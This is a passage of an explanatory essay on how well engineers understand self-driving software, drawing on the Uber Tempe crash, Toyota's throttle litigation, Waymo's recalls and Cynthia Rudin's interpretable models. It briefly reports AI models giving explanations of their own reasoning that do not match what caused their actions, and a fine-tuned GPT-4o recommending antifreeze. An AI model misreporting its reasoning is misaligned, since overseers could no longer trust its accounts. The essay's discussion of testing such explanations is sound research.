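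Waymo also does not explain what happens if the encoder and the vision-language model give conflicting outputs, for instance if one detects a clear lane and the other classifies the officer's raised hand as an order to stop. Tesla has not released the code that remains around its network, and Wayve has not documented its safety sub-system. None of the three has published the parameters of its cars' networks, so outside researchers cannot examine them as they have examined the neurons of downloadable language models.

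## Whether hand-written software is better understood than trained networks

The two disputes are linked by the assumption that people understand the rules they write but not what a network has learned. If this were right, anyone who knew which parts of a car's software were hand-written would also know which parts its engineers understand. Crash and recall investigations are a good test of this assumption because investigators have to explain why a particular car did what it did.

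### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. Uber had put an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done. The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

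| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
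| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. Two positions a second apart would have shown that the object was crossing the road at walking pace, whatever its label. Without that record, the software predicted the object's path from its label alone. It treated an "other" object as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had also not included crossing the road among the goals it assigned to pedestrians away from a crossing. The software could still have predicted such a path from a pedestrian's movements, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

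When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to recheck the hazard and the employee time to take over, although the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, if the hardest braking that Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, could not prevent the collision, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

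These limits lengthened the car's stopping distance, which is *v*² / (2 × *d*) for speed *v* and deceleration *d*. At the start of the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. With Uber's limit, it needed 26.6 metres to stop. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 20.7 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 miles per hour.

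NTSB does not say exactly which components Uber had trained. By 2018 companies normally used trained networks to recognise objects, and NTSB describes the other causes as design choices, so the likely division is this:

| Cause | Learned or written | What Uber did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Probably learned | Updated the software |
| A new label erased the object's history | Written | Kept the history |
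| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crossing | Written | Added the goal |
| Braking waited for one second | Written | Removed the delay |
| The car would not brake hard only to soften a crash | Written | Allowed it to |

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's braking on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

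Most of the faults in the software were therefore in rules that Uber's engineers could read. Some were plain omissions. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers had reported people crossing the road outside crosswalks. The effect of erasing an object's history whenever its label changed was harder to foresee. That rule does little harm if labels seldom change, but it was disastrous when a label changed several times in three seconds.

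Even so, the hand-written parts were easier to explain. The NTSB describes what each rule did and when. It says little about the labels except that identifying objects is difficult for any such system, which does not explain why the software labelled the same woman a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and an unknown object at 1.5 seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time, but this does not explain the earlier labels either.

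### Toyota's throttle

Toyota's engine software of the 2000s contained nothing learned from data, yet experts who read it disagreed about whether it could make a car speed up by itself. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota used sensors, a motor and software to replace the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. After drivers complained of sudden acceleration, the road-safety agency NHTSA asked NASA to investigate.

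NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to Toyota's code. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), they examined more than 280,000 lines, traced the logic with automated tools and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic interference. They found no path through the software that would open the throttle wide without input from the driver.

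They did identify two ways it could happen in theory. Two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together produce the same signal as a driver pressing the pedal. Or the main processor could malfunction and open the throttle without the monitoring system detecting it. The engineers found one pedal in which a tin whisker, a tiny metal crystal, had partly short-circuited the sensors, but warranty records did not suggest that such faults were common.

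NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large accelerations, but warned that a lack of proof did not rule them out. Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, was less careful. He said that there was no electronic cause, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a very different account in a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, killing a passenger, Barbara Schwarz, and injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. One of the plaintiffs' experts was Michael Barr, a software engineer. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) writes that lawyers suing Toyota had hired him, and that from January 2012 he led a team of seven engineers who read the code.

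Barr's argument was about tasks, the parts of a program that the processor runs repeatedly, each with its own job. He said that memory errors could stop, or "kill", one that he called Task X. This task controlled the throttle, but it also ran some of the safety checks meant to catch such a failure. He said that tests on a car had confirmed the loss of throttle control. Powell (2015), in *The heart of your Toyota has code so bad its embarrassing*, reprints testimony in which Barr said that tasks could die in different combinations and cause an "unpredictable range of vehicle misbehaviors". A program with 24 tasks, each either running or dead, would have 2^24 combinations, or about 16.8 million, which is too many to test in a car.

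The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

The verdict did not settle the technical question. The other software expert, Koopman (2014), lists 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver braked, but the marks would not show what had opened it. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (2013), a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor suggests that the trial showed plausible ways for the software to cause acceleration but no evidence linking them to this crash. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputes the theory about Task X. Its author had by then worked for several carmakers, while Barr had worked for the plaintiffs.

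Code can be so badly organised that its readers cannot understand it. Toyota's program had thousands of global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can change, so an engineer who sees a wrong value has many places to look for the cause. The program also kept no record that could show whether a task had stopped running in Bookout's car. But both teams knew what particular tasks were supposed to do and could argue about them, and Barr's team could stop one and watch what happened. Nobody has a comparable account of what each part of a large language model does.

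### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove past them. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. Its explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo blamed an interaction between two parts of its software. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on.

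This explanation is useful and about as specific as the NTSB's account of Uber's rules. But Waymo does not say why the new method made this mistake with school buses, or whether the method was a trained network, like the one used for prediction in the design the company published that month. Waymo writes that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", which could refer to a chain of written rules, a network's output or the engineers' interpretation.

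Waymo corrected the problem within two months of the first event it knows of, which was on 22 September. Engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo could have made this change by writing one rule or by training a network on examples of waiting, and it did not state in the filing which method it used.

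It also says only that the update followed "successful validation". Waymo's usual procedure starts with an AI system called the Critic, which looks for bad driving in the records of Waymo's cars. Waymo then generates examples of better driving, trains the software on them and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks it again. The company says that without a good critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model, so all three may miss some of the same problems.

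Further incidents soon cast doubt on the validation. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more in November, after software updates meant to solve the problem. Waymo was still updating cars for part of that month, which might account for some of the incidents. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying its fixes were sufficient.

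An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote employee's wrong answer, which no change to the prediction software would have corrected. Land Line's *Waymo investagated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes NTSB's preliminary findings that the car stopped correctly and sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

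In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations miss incidents that nobody reports to the police. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its recall filing, whereas schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, so the public explanation is still incomplete a year after the update.

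### Floods and closed motorways

Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026. In May it reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty car had encountered such a lane on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo responded that day by tightening its limits on driving in bad weather and changing its maps. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

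In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive onto closed sections of motorway. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 cases, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Some cars had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo kept its cars off motorways while it worked on a fix.

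In both cases, Waymo's first response was to restrict where or when its cars could drive. Such restrictions limit what the cars can do, but engineers can impose them without knowing why the software failed. Restrictions are also easier to check than a change in behaviour, since a car that never enters a motorway cannot enter a closed one.

### When a car gives its reasons

NHTSA wants explanations as well as corrections. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about the school buses, asks Waymo to briefly explain the decision-making behind each possible violation. If a video does not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", the agency also wants views of what the software had detected and planned.

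Such views are better evidence than a written explanation, as long as they show values the software used to choose its path. A written explanation can be wrong, as Claude's was when it described how it had added 36 and 59.

Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the scene in a simulation. Suppose a car slows from 30 to 10 miles per hour and its software lists a bus as the reason. The engineers remove the bus and run the simulation again. If the car slows only to 29, the bus probably was the reason. If it still slows to 12, the explanation was wrong or left out something important, such as a row of parked cars. They have to repeat the test in other scenes, because a reason that is correct on one street may be wrong on the next.

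Developers can also train a model to make its words and actions agree. Nvidia's engineers reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning had improved this agreement by 37% in Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning. Agreement is useful, but it doesn't show that the stated reason caused the action. A model could write that it will slow down for the bus, and then slow down because of the parked cars.

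The question that the car in Austin sent to Michigan is more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer determined what the car did next. Investigators could therefore see where the decision had gone wrong without interpreting any network.

### Rules that a computer learns and a person can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid the problem by training models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. When the data consists of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, many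 different models are often about equally accurate, and there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

Her best-known example comes from a program called CORELS, which she developed with colleagues. From the records of defendants in Florida, it learned this list for predicting whether a person would be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict yes.
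3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Rule 1 does not apply to a 22-year-old woman with two earlier offences, but rule 2 does, so the prediction is yes. If she were 24 with the same record, only the last rule would apply, and the prediction would be no. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program that courts use.

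Nobody wrote these rules. CORELS searched the possible lists for the one with the lowest score:

score = share of wrong predictions + *λ* × number of rules

The developer chooses *λ*. If it is 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong 34% of the time scores 0.37, and a list of ten rules that is wrong 33% of the time scores 0.43. The program would choose the shorter list, because the seven extra rules add 0.07 to the score and the lower error rate subtracts only 0.01.

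A reader can also see what to object to in the list. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record, and many people would consider that unjust however accurate the list was on average. But the list does not show why its predictions tend to come true. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

The method could suit some driving decisions, for example by learning a list of rules that use distance and closing speed. It does not work directly on camera images. A rule like "if pixel 40,217 is brighter than 0.6, brake" is easy to read but useless, because a pedestrian who moves slightly to the left appears in different pixels.

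Rudin and her colleagues have tried to make image recognition readable too. Their network ProtoPNet identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of photographs it was trained on, so it can show, for example, that it matched the bird's head to a particular sparrow's. But a trained network still measures how alike the two parts are. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this network could rate parts as similar when a person would see no resemblance, and that compressing the image files could change its comparisons. If a car used a network like this, its readable rules would still depend on labels that nobody could fully explain, as the rules in Uber's car did.

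### Judging a car by its crashes

When engineers cannot tell why a system acts as it does, they can still measure how often it causes harm. Waymo says that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on well over 100 million miles of driving. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

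In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the streets where Waymo operates. Two-vehicle crashes at junctions with a reported injury were 96% less frequent for Waymo (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types they examined was significantly more common for Waymo. This is better evidence about Waymo than Missy Cummings's claim in *IEEE Spectrum* that self-driving cars in general seem to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions.

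The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result in 2024 from insurance claims. Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, when human drivers would have been expected to have about 26. Because two is a small count, chance alone means the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 claims. That would be a reduction of 72% to 99%.

Waymo employees took part in both studies, so the results would be more convincing if an independent team with full access to the data confirmed them. The human averages used for comparison also include drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car could be smaller than these figures suggest.

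Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of average safety could be expected to have about 2.5 deaths in 200 million miles, with an 8% chance of having none.

Crash rates can also miss faults. The school-bus error caused no collisions, so it would not have appeared in these statistics. A single software release introduced the error after Waymo had driven about 100 million miles. The record of earlier versions is good evidence about a new version only if the new one behaves in much the same way.

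### Written or learned, understood or not

In these cases, people understand some of the written rules but not others, and the same is true of the learned rules. In the table, "understood" means that people can say what the system will do in each situation it was built for, and why.

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Written** | The two-second braking rule | Toyota's throttle software |
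| **Learned** | Rudin's list for predicting arrests | The fine-tuned GPT-4o that recommended antifreeze |

How easy a system is to understand depends more on its size and organisation than on whether its rules were written by hand or learned. A learned list of four lines is clearer than Toyota's 280,000 lines of tangled code. But large written programs tend to be easier to understand than large networks. Reading Toyota's code at one line per second would take just over three days, while reading the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at one per second would take almost 13,000 years. Programmers also wrote each line of code for some purpose, and many lines contain names that indicate it.

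The difference is greatest when something needs repair. Once investigators had found the rule that erased an object's history, Uber's engineers could change it and work out what the new rule would do to any sequence of labels. To make the labels themselves more consistent, they would normally have had to retrain a network and test it on many scenes to see whether it had improved and whether it made new mistakes.
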